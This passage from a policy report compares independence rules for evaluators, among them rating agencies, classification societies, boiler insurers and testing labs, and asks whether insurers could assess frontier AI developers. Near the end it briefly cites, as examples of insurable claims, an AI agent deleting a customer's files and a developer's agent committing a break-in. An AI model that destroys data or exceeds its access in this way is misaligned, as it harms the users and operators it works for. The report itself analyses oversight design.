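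The calculation leaves out holdings through diversified funds. The regulation also stops anyone with 5% of one agency from owning 5% or more of another, and it bars an agency and its larger shareholders from advising rated companies on their structure or finances. In 2019 the European Securities and Markets Authority, which enforces the regulation, fined three Fitch companies a little over €5 million in total after finding that a large shareholder in Fitch had sat on the boards of companies that Fitch rated.

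### Ship classification societies

A classification society inspects ships and certifies that the hull and machinery meet its technical rules. Governments also authorise societies to carry out inspections that international safety treaties require. Shipowners pay for the work, and insurers and charterers rely on the certificates.

The EU set minimum standards for these societies in a 1994 directive and tightened them after the tanker *Erika* broke up in 1999. The present rules are in *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), whose first annex contains three tests of independence. Shipowners, shipbuilders and businesses that equip, repair or operate ships may not control a society. A society may not depend substantially on one company for its revenue. Neither a society nor its surveyors may inspect a ship if they have "business, personal or family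 links" to its owner or operator.

The independence tests have no exceptions, but their wording leaves much to judgement. The annex does not define "substantially dependent", whereas the SEC sets a threshold for rating agencies at 10% of revenue. Taken literally, "business links" would rule out every paying customer, so the phrase must mean more than an ordinary inspection fee.

An insurance policy would probably be a business link of this kind. If a society insured a tanker's hull and also certified the tanker as seaworthy, the value of its insurance contract with the owner would depend on the ship's condition. On that reading, the regulation would prevent the combination. The limit on control, however, does not mention insurers, so a marine insurer could apparently own a classification society, although the society would have trouble inspecting any ship its parent insured. Insurers' close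 ties to this business date from 1760, when underwriters who met at Lloyd's coffee house in London set up the first society to help them judge the ships they were asked to insure.

The European Commission recognises societies centrally, as EUR-Lex's *EU sea safety* explains, and EU governments can authorise only recognised societies to carry out inspections. The Commission can demand corrections, impose fines and ultimately withdraw recognition. That gives it more leverage than Texas has over TWIA's suppliers, because a society that loses recognition loses this work across the EU. The regulation, amended in 2014 (European Commission, 2016), remains in force.

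### Securities analysts

A bank that helps a company sell new shares often underwrites them, meaning it buys them and resells them to investors. It loses money if investors will not pay the expected price. The same bank may employ research analysts who tell investors whether the shares are worth buying. In that case, the bank evaluates the shares while also selling them and bearing some of the risk.

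This arrangement produced a scandal during the internet boom of the late 1990s. Investigators found that Henry Blodget, a star analyst at Merrill Lynch, had disparaged internet shares in private emails while his firm's reports recommended them. In its *Statement Regarding Global Settlement Related to Analyst Conflicts of Interest* (2003), the SEC accused ten firms of failing to keep their research independent of their investment banking interests. The firms agreed to pay $487.5 million in penalties, $387.5 million in disgorged profits, $432.5 million for independent research and $80 million for investor education, according to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003). The SEC (2003) announced court approval of the $1.4 billion settlement that October, and two more firms settled on much the same terms in 2004, according to WilmerHale (2015).

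The settlement let the banks keep doing research but required them to separate their analysts from their investment bankers and pay for research by outside firms. The ban on auditors' side services, by contrast, makes a firm choose between auditing a client and selling it those services.

Rule 2241 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that supervises US brokers under the SEC, now separates research analysts from bankers. It replaced older stock exchange and dealer association rules in 2015 (FINRA, 2015). The rule, *Research Analysts and Research Reports*, requires each firm to have written policies that keep bankers from influencing what analysts publish and earn. Bankers may not review a report before publication, supervise analysts or help to decide their pay. Analysts' pay may not depend on particular banking deals, and a committee without bankers must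 approve it every year. Analysts may not attend pitches for banking business or help to market an offering, and the firm may not promise favourable coverage to win a client.

The rules separating analysts from underwriters also impose waiting periods. After a firm underwrites a company's first public share offering, its analysts generally have to wait at least ten days before publishing research on the company. The wait is three days after a later offering that the firm manages. Companies below a certain size, called emerging growth companies in US law, are exempt, and the firm's compliance staff can allow earlier publication when there is significant news.

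The firm may keep its own stake but has to disclose it. In each report, it must state whether it owns 1% or more of the company's shares, has managed an offering for the company in the past year, or expects to seek banking fees from it in the next three months. It must also give the share of its ratings that are "buy", "hold" and "sell", and how many companies in each group were recent banking clients. Readers can use these figures to judge whether banking ties may be affecting the ratings, which is harder to do from a bare statement of interest. If 60% of the companies rated "buy" were clients, but only 10% of those rated "sell" were, readers would have some reason to discount the next "buy".

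However, a firm can omit a disclosure that would reveal confidential information about a future banking deal, so readers may not learn of the conflict when the firm has the most to gain. For certain fees that an affiliate earns, the firm can also comply by keeping the analyst unaware of them, on the theory that an analyst cannot favour a client without knowing it is one.

Firms that have averaged no more than ten managed deals and $5 million in banking revenue a year over three years are exempt from the rules on bankers' review of reports, pay and budgets, but they must still protect analysts from pressure. FINRA can grant other exemptions in exceptional cases.

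The settlement has now largely ended. The SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) reports that the agency consented on 5 December 2025 to end the remaining restrictions, partly because Rule 2241 covered the same conflicts. The banks had argued that the restrictions, including a communications firewall, were no longer necessary, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025). NYU's *SEC v. Morgan Stanley & Co. Incorporated* (2025) records a judge's order of 16 December granting Morgan Stanley's request. Mondo Visione published a statement praising the change as "good government reform".

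Ending the settlement gave the banks more room to design their own barriers. Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) contrasts the settlement's rigid, court-supervised safeguards with FINRA's more principles-based oversight. Under either approach, the bank has the same interest in a successful share sale. Analysts no longer earn bonuses from particular deals, but outsiders cannot easily see whether the bank subtly pressures them.

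### Mould inspectors in Texas

Mould became expensive for Texas home insurers around 2001. In 2001 a jury awarded Melinda Ballard, whose house near Austin had become uninhabitable, about $32 million against her insurer. An appeals court later cut the award to about $4 million. Claims rose sharply, as did the number of firms offering to find and remove mould. In 2003 the Texas Legislature created a licensing system for both trades.

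Section 1958.155 of the Texas Occupations Code bars a licensed firm or person from both assessing and cleaning up mould on the same project. It also bars anyone from owning an interest in both the assessment firm and the cleanup firm on a project. Licence holders must tell the state who owns them, which helps officials detect common ownership. Subsection (f), the reinsurance bar, has no equivalent ownership test.

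An inspector might earn $500 for a report and $10,000 if the same firm did the work that the report called for, which gives the firm a reason to find problems. That interest reverses once the work is finished. Texas requires a licensed assessor to certify that the clean-up has succeeded before the owner receives a certificate, and a firm judging its own clean-up would have a strong reason to pass it.

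The law does not require a remediation licence if the mould covers less than 25 contiguous square feet. An assessor and a cleaner with separate owners can still send each other customers, which could recreate part of the incentive. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation still enforces the law and can impose fines and act against licences.

The rule is easy to follow because Texas has many inspectors and many cleaning firms. A suspicious homeowner can also pay a second inspector to look at the same wall. Separation is harder when few firms have the skills, as TWIA found when only Aon bid to run its models.

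### The Insurance Services Office

Insurers formed the Insurance Services Office (ISO) in 1971 by merging many local and national rating bureaus. ISO collected claims data from its members, calculated advisory prices and drafted standard policies. Pooling the data made sense because no single insurer sees enough claims to estimate every risk reliably. But insurers also chose ISO's board, so the evaluator was controlled by parties with a stake in its estimates and policy wording.

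In 1988 a group of states, eventually nineteen, sued ISO and several large insurers, reinsurers and brokers. The states alleged that the insurers and reinsurers had conspired to narrow the standard liability policy for businesses, partly by excluding pollution and by covering only claims made while the policy was in force, instead of any harm that occurred during that time. According to the states, London reinsurers put pressure on ISO to change its forms by refusing to reinsure policies with terms the alleged conspirators opposed.

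US law exempts much of the insurance business from federal antitrust law where states regulate it, but the exemption does not cover boycotts. In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court read "boycott" more narrowly than the appeals court had, but it let part of the case continue and held that the London reinsurers could face claims under US law. In a 1994 settlement, the defendants paid $36 million and ISO reorganised its board so that insurers no longer held a majority.

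From about 1990, ISO stopped giving members advisory final prices, which included an allowance for expenses and profit, and gave them only the expected cost of claims. Each insurer then had to add its own costs and profit. ISO still estimated the risk, but pricing, which competitors should decide separately, went back to the insurers.

ISO became a for-profit company in 1997. When it bought AIR Worldwide, a catastrophe modeller, in 2002, insurers were still among ISO's main shareholders. They sold many of their shares when ISO's new parent, Verisk, listed on the stock market in 2009. Insurers no longer control the board of Verisk, which also drafted the optional clauses that exclude generative AI.

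The settlement bound only the parties, so the case created no general rule against insurers owning or running a data body. Courts used the settlement to enforce competition law, and nobody had to prove that ISO's loss estimates were wrong. Still, the case shows that insurers can use a shared evaluator to reduce what customers can buy, even when the evaluator's data are sound.

### What each rule reaches

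Only ISO's reorganisation dealt directly with insurers. It limited their power over an evaluator but did not stop the evaluator from selling insurance. None of the legal texts expressly bars an evaluator from insuring the risk it assesses, although the EU's ban on business links between a classification society and a shipowner probably has that effect. The other rules cover ownership, side services or sales, so they are only analogies for insurance.

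| Regime | Ownership | Insuring the risk | Selling the product or remedy | Advice and other paid work | Reliance on one client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company auditors, section 201 | No, but separate SEC rules apply | No | Bans brokerage and investment banking for the client | Bans listed services; others need approval | No |
| US rating agencies, Rule 17g-5 | Bans direct holdings by the agency and the analysts involved | Not on the banned list | Keeps analysts out of sales; allows an underwriting affiliate with disclosure | Bans advice on structure | Bans ratings for a client at 10% of revenue |
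| EU rating agencies | Also covers shareholders, at 5% and 10% | Not expressly | Limited | Bans advice on structure | Disclosure above 5% of revenue |
| EU ship classification societies | Bans control by owners, builders, repairers and operators | Probably, as a business link | Bans control by firms that equip or repair ships | Bans business links with the shipowner | Bans substantial dependence |
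| US securities analysts, Rule 2241 | Disclosure at 1% for the firm | Allows underwriting of shares, behind a wall | Allowed, behind a wall | Disclosure | No |
| Texas mould inspectors | Bans common ownership with the cleaner | No | Bans clean-up on the same project | No | No |
| ISO settlement | Ended insurers' majority on the board | Limited control by insurers | No | No | No |

How well these precedents apply to insurance depends partly on whether the evaluator gains from a high or a low estimate of the risk. The Texas mould law is closer to the Texas reinsurance bar than the better-known rules on auditors and rating agencies are, although it has nothing to do with insurance. Both Texas rules deal with sellers who gain from a high estimate, whereas auditors and rating agencies usually gain by pleasing clients with a low one. None of the rules in the table was written for an insurer that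 has already sold the policy and would pay for a mistake in its own estimate.

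## Where does the law let insurers do the inspecting?

US states accept boiler safety inspections by the companies that insure the boilers, and the federal workplace safety regulator accepts product tests from a laboratory that belongs to a property insurer. In both cases one firm or corporate group combines roles that the Texas windstorm law separates. Nuclear plants have a mixed arrangement. An industry body rates each plant, and a separate insurer considers the rating when it sets premiums.

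### Boilers

Boilers exploded often enough in the nineteenth century to support an insurance business. By one widely repeated count, North America had at least 10,000 boiler explosions between 1870 and 1910, or about 250 a year. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB), which opened in Connecticut in 1866 and now belongs to the reinsurer Munich Re, sold inspection and insurance together. Its inspectors examined a boiler before the company would insure it and again during the policy, and the premium covered the cost of these visits. If an inspector found a crack in time, HSB avoided a claim.

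State rules came later. A boiler explosion in 1905 wrecked a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts adopted boiler rules two years later, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional body, published the first edition of its boiler code in 1915. In 1919 state and city officials formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which commissions individual inspectors. Insurers already employed people who could inspect boilers, and the new rules relied on them.

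Insurers inspect boilers both during construction and in use, and their stake is different at each stage.

A manufacturer that wants to put ASME's mark on a boiler or a pressure vessel (a closed tank that holds gas or liquid under pressure) must first contract with an authorized inspection agency. The agency's inspector checks that the manufacturer has done the design calculations, chooses the points at which work must stop for inspection, and watches the pressure test. The manufacturer may apply the mark only after the inspector signs its report. For decades the code allowed only two kinds of agency, a government inspectorate or an insurer licensed to write boiler insurance. The inspector could not work for the manufacturer, except where a company built vessels for its own use.

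ASME still accredits insurers as a category of their own. ASME's *AIA Accreditation Program Guide to Information Appearing on Certificates of Accreditation* lets an insurer work through an affiliated inspection organisation whose inspectors hold the right commissions. National Board (2022) requires the agency to obtain a second certificate before it employs inspectors for new construction. ASME's *Organizations Holding Authorized Inspection Agency Certificates of Accreditation* (2025) includes both a property insurer, Factory Mutual Insurance Company, and a ship classification society, DNV. The National Board's *AIA Listing* includes the safety authority of British Columbia and Bureau Veritas Inspection and Insurance Company, whose parent is an inspection group. When only governments and insurers could serve as agencies, such a group had a good reason to own an insurer.

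An insurer usually has little money at risk while a vessel is being built. The manufacturer pays for the inspection, and another company may insure the vessel once it is in use. An insurer's employee inspecting in a boiler maker's workshop therefore has much the same stake as a company auditor. ASME's *AIA Checklist* (2026) calls for each agency's management to commit to inspectors who are free of real or perceived conflicts of interest and of commercial and financial pressure. ASME accredits insurers on these terms, so it evidently does not consider the insurance business itself a conflict.

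Once the boiler is running, its insurer does stand to lose money. Washington State's boiler law, which resembles those of many other states, works like this:

- The state's chief boiler inspector commissions an insurer's employees as "special inspectors" if they pass an examination or hold equivalent credentials.
- A special inspector examines the boilers that the company insures, and their owners do not pay the state's inspection fee.
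- The company files each report with the chief inspector within 30 days, and the state issues the certificate that the owner needs to operate the boiler.
- The certificate lapses if the boiler ceases to be insured.

The state does not pay special inspectors, and an insurer's inspector who leaves the boiler insurance business loses the commission to inspect. The inspector can therefore keep it only while working for a company with a stake in the risk.

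Insurers can also act faster than a regulator. A standard boiler policy lets the insurer's representative suspend cover immediately, by written notice, if they find the boiler dangerous. Because the state certificate depends on the insurance, an owner who ignores the warning may also lose the right to run the boiler.

Under common policy conditions drafted by the Insurance Services Office, an insurer's surveys concern only whether to insure and at what price, and the insurer does not warrant that the premises are safe. This disclaimer does not apply to inspections that lead to official certificates for boilers, pressure vessels or elevators. An insurer that surveys a warehouse purely for its own purposes may therefore also inspect the boiler there for an official certificate.

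In some cases, owners can also inspect their own vessels. According to the National Board's *Inspection Organizations*, the Board accredits "owner-user" organisations, such as refinery companies, as well as authorized inspection agencies. Inspectors at owner-user organisations hold National Board commissions.

Much of the trust in boiler inspection comes from the published code, which sets the minimum wall thickness and the pressure at which a relief valve must open. A second inspector can therefore check the insurer's conclusion with a gauge. The state holds the reports and can send its own inspector to check the same boiler.

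Competition between insurers discourages exaggerated findings but rewards leniency, because an owner who finds one insurer too strict or too expensive can move to another. The code and the state's certificate limit how lenient a rival can be.

Boiler insurers also find out fairly quickly when they are wrong. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 boilers and expects ten serious failures a year. If its inspectors grow careless and the failure rate doubles, it should expect 20. Bad luck alone would produce 20 or more failures in only about one year in 300, so within a year the company would have strong evidence of a problem, and it would be paying the extra claims. Insurers' overall contribution to safety is harder to judge. Explosions became much rarer in the twentieth century, but better steel, welding, the code and compulsory inspection all arrived over the same period.

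### Product-testing laboratories

Fire insurers also paid for early product testing. They sent William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, to examine the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, and the next year they backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). An association of fire insurers later supported it, but manufacturers' fees gradually replaced the insurers' money, so UL's income now comes largely from companies that make the products rather than from companies that lose money when the products catch fire. UL Solutions, the company that now does the testing, listed its shares in New York in 2024.

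Factory Mutual kept its tie to insurance. It grew out of mutual insurers, which are owned by their policyholders, and began testing products in 1886. Roofing Contractor's *Questioning the Changes* describes Factory Mutual's laboratory, now called FM Approvals, as a business unit of the property insurer FM Global, which has since shortened its name to FM.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to use tested versions of certain equipment, such as electrical devices, fire extinguishers and fuel cans, and many of its standards once named UL and Factory Mutual as the testers. A Baltimore laboratory, MET Electrical Testing, sued over the arrangement. UL and Factory Mutual did not object when OSHA removed their names from 23 provisions and opened the work to any "nationally recognized testing laboratory" that met its criteria (Federal Register, 1988).

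One of those criteria is independence. The current eCFR text of section 1910.7 of OSHA's regulations requires a laboratory to be "completely independent" of employers who must use the tested equipment and of the manufacturers and vendors of the products it tests. OSHA explained in 1988 that the authorities who enforce fire and electrical codes had long relied on independent testing, and that it was not criticizing laboratories owned by manufacturers. The rule does not mention insurers, which is unsurprising because insurers had created the two laboratories OSHA had relied on until then.

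OSHA applied the test to Factory Mutual when the laboratory sought to renew its recognition. OSHA's notice *Factory Mutual Research Corporation* (1995) summarises the application. The laboratory argued that it was a non-profit corporation, that no manufacturer, supplier or distributor of the products owned or controlled it, and that it had no financial interest in any such company. The notice also shows that it worked closely with the rest of its group. Its approvals division had about 75 technical staff, while affiliates with some 960 inspectors in the United States and 300 overseas did most of the follow-up visits to factories. Another affiliate supplied legal, accounting and personnel services.

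Nobody commented on the application, and OSHA renewed the recognition that August. The final notice, also titled *Factory Mutual Research Corporation* (1995), has one sentence on independence, in which OSHA finds the laboratory independent of employers, manufacturers and vendors. The notice does not mention insurance. OSHA also approved 16 test standards that Factory Mutual had written, so the same group could write a standard, test products against it and inspect the factories that made them.

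OSHA's *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (1999) listed things that could compromise a laboratory's independence, including significant financing from a supplier or major user of the products it tests, or ownership of more than 2% of the laboratory by such a company or its major owners. These limits could in theory have applied to FM, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, many of whom run factories that use tested equipment. But a single policyholder is unlikely to own as much as 2% of a large mutual.

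A much more remote link to a manufacturer caused trouble for another laboratory, Curtis-Straus. OSHA (2011) traced its ownership through several companies to Wendel, a French investment firm that held 58% of the laboratory and about 11% of Legrand, a maker of electrical equipment. OSHA preliminarily found that Curtis-Straus was not independent. However, its policy allowed it to impose conditions instead of withdrawing recognition, such as limits on the suppliers whose products a laboratory could certify. *Curtis-Straus LLC* (2014) announced that OSHA had renewed the laboratory's recognition. Curtis-Straus belonged to Bureau Veritas, the same inspection group that has its own insurance company on the boiler lists. Owning an insurer has not kept the group from inspecting boilers, even though the 11% stake in a manufacturer counted against its laboratory.

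OSHA's *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (2019), which replaced the 1999 version, now requires a laboratory to identify each risk to its impartiality and either eliminate it or control it well enough to keep the confidence of a "reasonable person". This test is broad enough to cover an insurer's interest, which the regulation itself leaves out. OSHA nevertheless renewed its recognition of FM's laboratory in *FM Approvals LLC* (2021) and widened it in *FM Approvals LLC* (2026).

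OSHA treats an insurer's affiliate as independent unless the affiliate has ties to those who make, sell or use the equipment. There is a reasonable case for this. If a sprinkler valve fails in a fire, FM may have to pay for the damage to the factory, so it has no obvious reason to pass a bad valve. It has more reason to be too strict, because it benefits when a fire does less damage, while the manufacturer pays for the extra testing and the policyholder pays for the better valve.

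A manufacturer that finds FM too strict can take the product to UL or another recognised laboratory, and OSHA will accept the result. That choice helps less when the customer is insured by FM, which recommends FM-approved products. The other checks are much the same as for boilers. Laboratories test against published standards, OSHA audits them, and fires are common enough to expose a badly designed test.

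### Grades of independence

OSHA requires a recognised laboratory that relies on another firm's inspection reports to check that the firm meets ISO/IEC 17020:2012, an international standard for inspection bodies. The standard requires every inspection body to be impartial, but sorts them into three types rather than requiring all of them to be independent.

| Type | Position of the inspection body | Whom it may serve | Example |
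|---|---|---|---|
| A | Independent of the parties; neither it nor a closely linked company designs, makes, supplies, installs, buys, owns, uses or maintains the items it inspects | Anyone | A firm that only inspects pressure vessels |
| B | A separate, identifiable part of an organisation that does some of these things | Only its own organisation | A refinery's inspection department |
| C | An identifiable part, though not necessarily a separate one, of such an organisation | Its own organisation and others | A crane maker that also inspects other companies' cranes |

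A Type C body must keep inspection apart from its other work, and the person who designed or made an item generally may not inspect it. The National Board's owner-user organisations closely resemble Type B bodies.

The types let a regulator match the degree of independence to the job. It could require a Type A body for the certificate that the public relies on and accept a refinery's own Type B department for the monthly checks in between. A ban on every inspector with a tie to the owner would exclude the refinery's staff, who know its equipment.

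The standard leaves unclear whether an insurer's inspection arm can qualify as Type A. Insuring an item is not among the activities that exclude a body from Type A. But a Type A body must also be independent of "the parties involved", and a company that will pay for the damage is arguably one of them, so an accreditor could reasonably decide either way. The type also describes only how a body is organised. A Type A firm that depends on one large client may be under more pressure than a refinery's own inspector, who could be injured if a vessel burst.

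### Nuclear plants

US nuclear plants buy two main kinds of insurance. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of many insurance companies that share the risk, covers liability for harm to the public. Federal rules require $500 million of this cover for each large plant. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the power companies own, covers damage to the plant itself and the cost of cleaning it up.

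ANI sends its own engineers to the plants. They look closely at how a plant measures and records radiation, because a worker or neighbour may sue over a cancer decades after the alleged exposure, and the records would be the main evidence. ANI adjusts each plant's premium with a rating based partly on its operating performance. It also holds back part of the premium and returns it about ten years later if claims have been low, which gives the plants a long-term reason to avoid accidents.

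The power companies separately fund an evaluator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They created it in 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends about two weeks at each site, watching operators work and reviewing maintenance and training. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It reports the grade to the company's management and shows the industry's chief executives how their plants compare, but it does not publish the grades.

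NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO and uses INPO's grades in setting premiums, so a poor evaluation costs a plant money. NEIL also does its own loss-control inspections, particularly of fire protection. INPO does not earn more when a premium rises, and NEIL cannot change the grade to justify a higher charge. The main evaluator therefore does not share the insurer's financial stake, but the insurer can still use what the evaluator knows.

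The separation is incomplete because the same power companies pay for INPO and own NEIL. Each company has a strong reason to want other companies' plants treated strictly, even if it might press for leniency at its own. Under the federal liability scheme, if an accident costs more than $500 million, all reactor operators must contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor they operate. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.58 billion for an accident at a competitor's plant.

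INPO's secrecy is harder to judge. Plant staff may speak more freely to visiting colleagues if their remarks won't be published, but outsiders cannot check whether the grades are fair. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, partly offsets this by stationing its own inspectors at every operating plant and publishing their findings.

Even overlapping inspections can miss a serious fault. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO nor the regulator had caught it.

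### What a rare catastrophe lacks

Boiler insurers have losses often enough that they would notice within a year if careless inspection doubled the risk, and could correct their inspectors. Insurers of rare catastrophes have few losses and, as with storm models, they learn little from quiet years. If a country had 100 reactors, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of a severe accident in a year, and careless inspection doubled that chance, there would still be a 67% chance of going 20 years without one.

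Nuclear evaluators partly make up for this by studying smaller events, such as unplanned shutdowns, pump failures and operators' mistakes. These happen often enough to count and compare between plants. They are useful if small and large failures have the same causes, which is plausible for poor maintenance but less certain for a kind of accident that nobody has seen. Davis-Besse had been running with few outward signs of how close it was to trouble.

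Rival insurers are scarce too. No single company wants to carry a loss that could ruin it, so insurers share the risk through a pool, and firms that might have competed on price and criticised each other's inspections become partners. A plant that disagrees with ANI's assessment cannot easily find another insurer to check it.

State oversight and a published code are possible even when accidents are rare, and nuclear power has plenty of both. But they are less useful then, because the regulator has the same short accident record as the insurer. Boiler engineers, by contrast, could revise their code after each year's explosions. Frontier AI has no settled equivalent of the ASME boiler code, so a second inspector would have no agreed measurement to repeat. Some AI insurers now take boiler insurance as their model, and the comparison fits common failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's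 files, better than it fits a catastrophe.

Finally, an insurer's own loss stops at the policy limit. A typical boiler policy can cover most of the damage from a typical explosion, so the insurer has good reason to care about nearly all of it. But ANI pays at most $500 million for a site, whether the accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion.

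## Does having money at risk make an evaluator more careful?

An insurer that passes a faulty boiler may have to pay when it bursts. Opponents of separation rules would like whoever evaluates a frontier AI model to face the same pressure. An auditor hired by the developer can lose the client by writing a harsh report but pays nothing if a model it approved causes harm, whereas an insurer that misjudges the model pays claims.

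This argument is good when an insurer can cover the loss in full. It is much weaker for a catastrophe, because the insurer pays only up to the policy limit. An insurer that is also the only evaluator may even gain by overstating the risk.

### Insurers in place of hired verifiers

Several US proposals would have the government set safety goals for AI and license private bodies to check whether developers meet them. These independent verification organizations (IVOs) would compete for developers' business. The FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to hire one.

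Weil (2026) argued in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that this design repeats the mistake of the credit rating agencies. Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, expects developers to pick whichever IVO grades most leniently, so competition would lower standards. The government could revoke a lenient IVO's licence, but only if it had the expertise to recognise leniency, and the proposals exist because it lacks that expertise. He objects even more to schemes in which a certificate protects the developer from lawsuits. The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer a reason to reduce the risk by any means worth the cost, but a protected developer only has to do what earns the certificate.

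Writing on 29 July 2026, Weil gave California's SB 813 as his example of a shield and said it had failed. Six weeks later the governor signed an amended version with a voluntary tier of IVOs and no duty on developers to get an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Weil's broader complaint, that developers choose their own verifiers, does not depend on what happened to the bill.

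He would instead require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but insurers would judge how dangerous each developer is. Like Trout, he expects insurers to price accurately because mistakes in either direction cost them money. Each policy would cover the whole developer for a year. A major change, such as a new training run or a decision to publish a model's weights so that anyone can run it, would trigger a fresh assessment. Insurers would charge more when they could not tell how risky a system was, which would give developers a reason to make their systems easier to inspect.

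Weil's best historical examples do not quite match his proposal. Fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories in its early decades, and car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they protect people in crashes. In both cases, insurers with money at risk wanted honest tests and paid for them, but the organizations doing the tests did not sell insurance. Weil also says an insurer could hire an independent firm to do the evaluation. His argument therefore supports letting insurers choose the evaluator instead of the developer doing so, but it does not show that the evaluator has to be an insurer.

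Developers would also still choose their insurer. A developer that wanted an easy assessment could look for an insurer that wanted its business, just as it could look for a friendly auditor. Unlike the auditor, a lenient insurer would pay the claims that followed, but the smaller those claims, the less reason it would have to be strict.

### A $50 billion harm and a $500 million policy

Suppose a developer's models have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $50 billion harm, and its liability policy pays at most $500 million. The expected harm is 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million a year. The insurer's expected payment is 0.1% of $500 million, or $0.5 million a year. If someone removed the danger entirely, the insurer would get 1% of the benefit.

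An insurer that would pay for only 1% of the expected harm has too little at stake to justify serious precautions. Suppose better containment during testing would cost $2 million a year and halve the risk, preventing $25 million a year of expected harm but saving the insurer only $250,000. An insurer that considered only its own costs would not insist on the containment, or spend $2 million on tests to find out whether it was needed.

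Higher limits help, but slowly. The table keeps the same 0.1% chance and the same $50 billion harm.

| Policy limit | Insurer's expected payment per year | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.05 million | 0.1% |
| $500 million | $0.5 million | 1% |
| $2 billion | $2 million | 4% |
| $20 billion | $20 million | 40% |

The smallest limit equals the maximum Munich Re offers on its policy for AI errors. The containment measure would pay for itself only if the insurer's limit were above $4 billion.

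Limits of that size do not exist yet. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reported conversations with insurers about compulsory cover for AI catastrophes. He concluded that a few large insurers might offer a few hundred million dollars of it, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that the market would probably fail much beyond $500 million. He estimated that commercial insurers could never cover more than about $20 billion.

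If that price held for a $500 million policy, the developer would pay $30 million to $50 million a year. This is 60 to 100 times the expected claims of $0.5 million a year at the example's 0.1% chance of catastrophe, so the insurers either believe the chance is far greater or are charging mainly for their uncertainty. If a tenth of the premium were profit, losing the account would cost the insurer $3 million to $5 million a year, which is also well above the expected claims in the example. This would give the insurer some of the same reasons to be lenient as a hired auditor.

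Weil concedes most of this. He wrote that for extreme risks, insurers would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums do not reflect.

Expected payments understate an insurer's concern about very large claims. A single $500 million claim can threaten an insurer's solvency, and regulators start to intervene when its capital runs low. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. But an insurer that keeps only 20% of a $500 million policy and passes the rest to reinsurers cuts its largest possible loss to $100 million. The reinsurers then have a reason to check its work, though each may hold only a small share.

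Weil's stronger reply is that the same precautions prevent both small and large harms. He blamed the July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, on weakened safeguards and failed containment, and he thinks a far worse accident would begin with the same failures. Suppose the developer in the example also has a 5% yearly chance of a $100 million claim from an ordinary break-in by one of its agents, and better containment would halve that chance too. The insurer would then save another $2.5 million a year on average, so it would have good reason to demand the $2 million measure.

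The effect of having money at risk depends on the danger. Weak containment will probably cause small incidents before a large one, and claims from those incidents would give an insurer a reason to check the containment. But a safeguard that stops a model from helping someone make a biological weapon may never prevent an ordinary claim, so routine losses would give the insurer no reason to check whether the safeguard worked.

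### Who has more to lose, the insurer or the developer?

A rich developer may have much more to lose than its insurer. If courts could collect $20 billion from the developer once the policy had paid out, the developer's own expected loss would be $20 million a year, 40 times the insurer's. In theory, it would already want the $2 million containment measure.

Trout answers that developers misjudge their own interests. He described founders of technology start-ups as unusually optimistic and tolerant of risk, and he suspects that the company most willing to race ahead is also the one that most underestimates the danger. A developer also pays the full cost of its safety research while competitors share the benefit. An insurer has no product to launch, and its business depends on not being optimistic. That is a reason to want an outsider's opinion, but an outsider who doesn't sell insurance could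 also give one.

Compulsory insurance matters most for developers with less money. A company with $200 million in assets cannot lose more than that, whatever harm it causes, so it has little reason to buy a $500 million policy by choice. If the law requires the policy, the company has to start paying this year, through the premium, for some of the harm it might cause much later.

All of this depends on liability law, because a liability insurer pays only what its client owes. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told a state panel that insurance probably would not work without liability. In the example, if victims had only a one-in-five chance of winning in court, the insurer's expected payment would fall from $0.5 million to $0.1 million, even though the harm would be as large as before.

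There are several proposals for putting more money behind the largest harms:

- Developers could share the losses that a failed competitor cannot pay. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) published an argument that this would give each company a reason to monitor the others, and might lead them to insure one another as many large US law firms do.
- The government could charge for the risk in advance. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory fee for each large training run, which would rise with the computing power used.
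- Investors could bear the loss through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a version in which a separate legal entity holds the investors' money as collateral, so it is there when disaster strikes.

None of these proposals requires the evaluator to be the one who pays. A bond investor, for example, has money at risk but cannot test a model, and so relies on someone else's estimate.

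The nuclear industry's history is a reason to be cautious about relying on shared losses to make companies careful. Trout noted that in 1975 Congress made reactor operators share the cost of large accidents, but the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) only after the accident at Three Mile Island four years later. Companies may find it too easy to ignore a cost they would face only after a disaster.

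### When the only insurer is also the only evaluator

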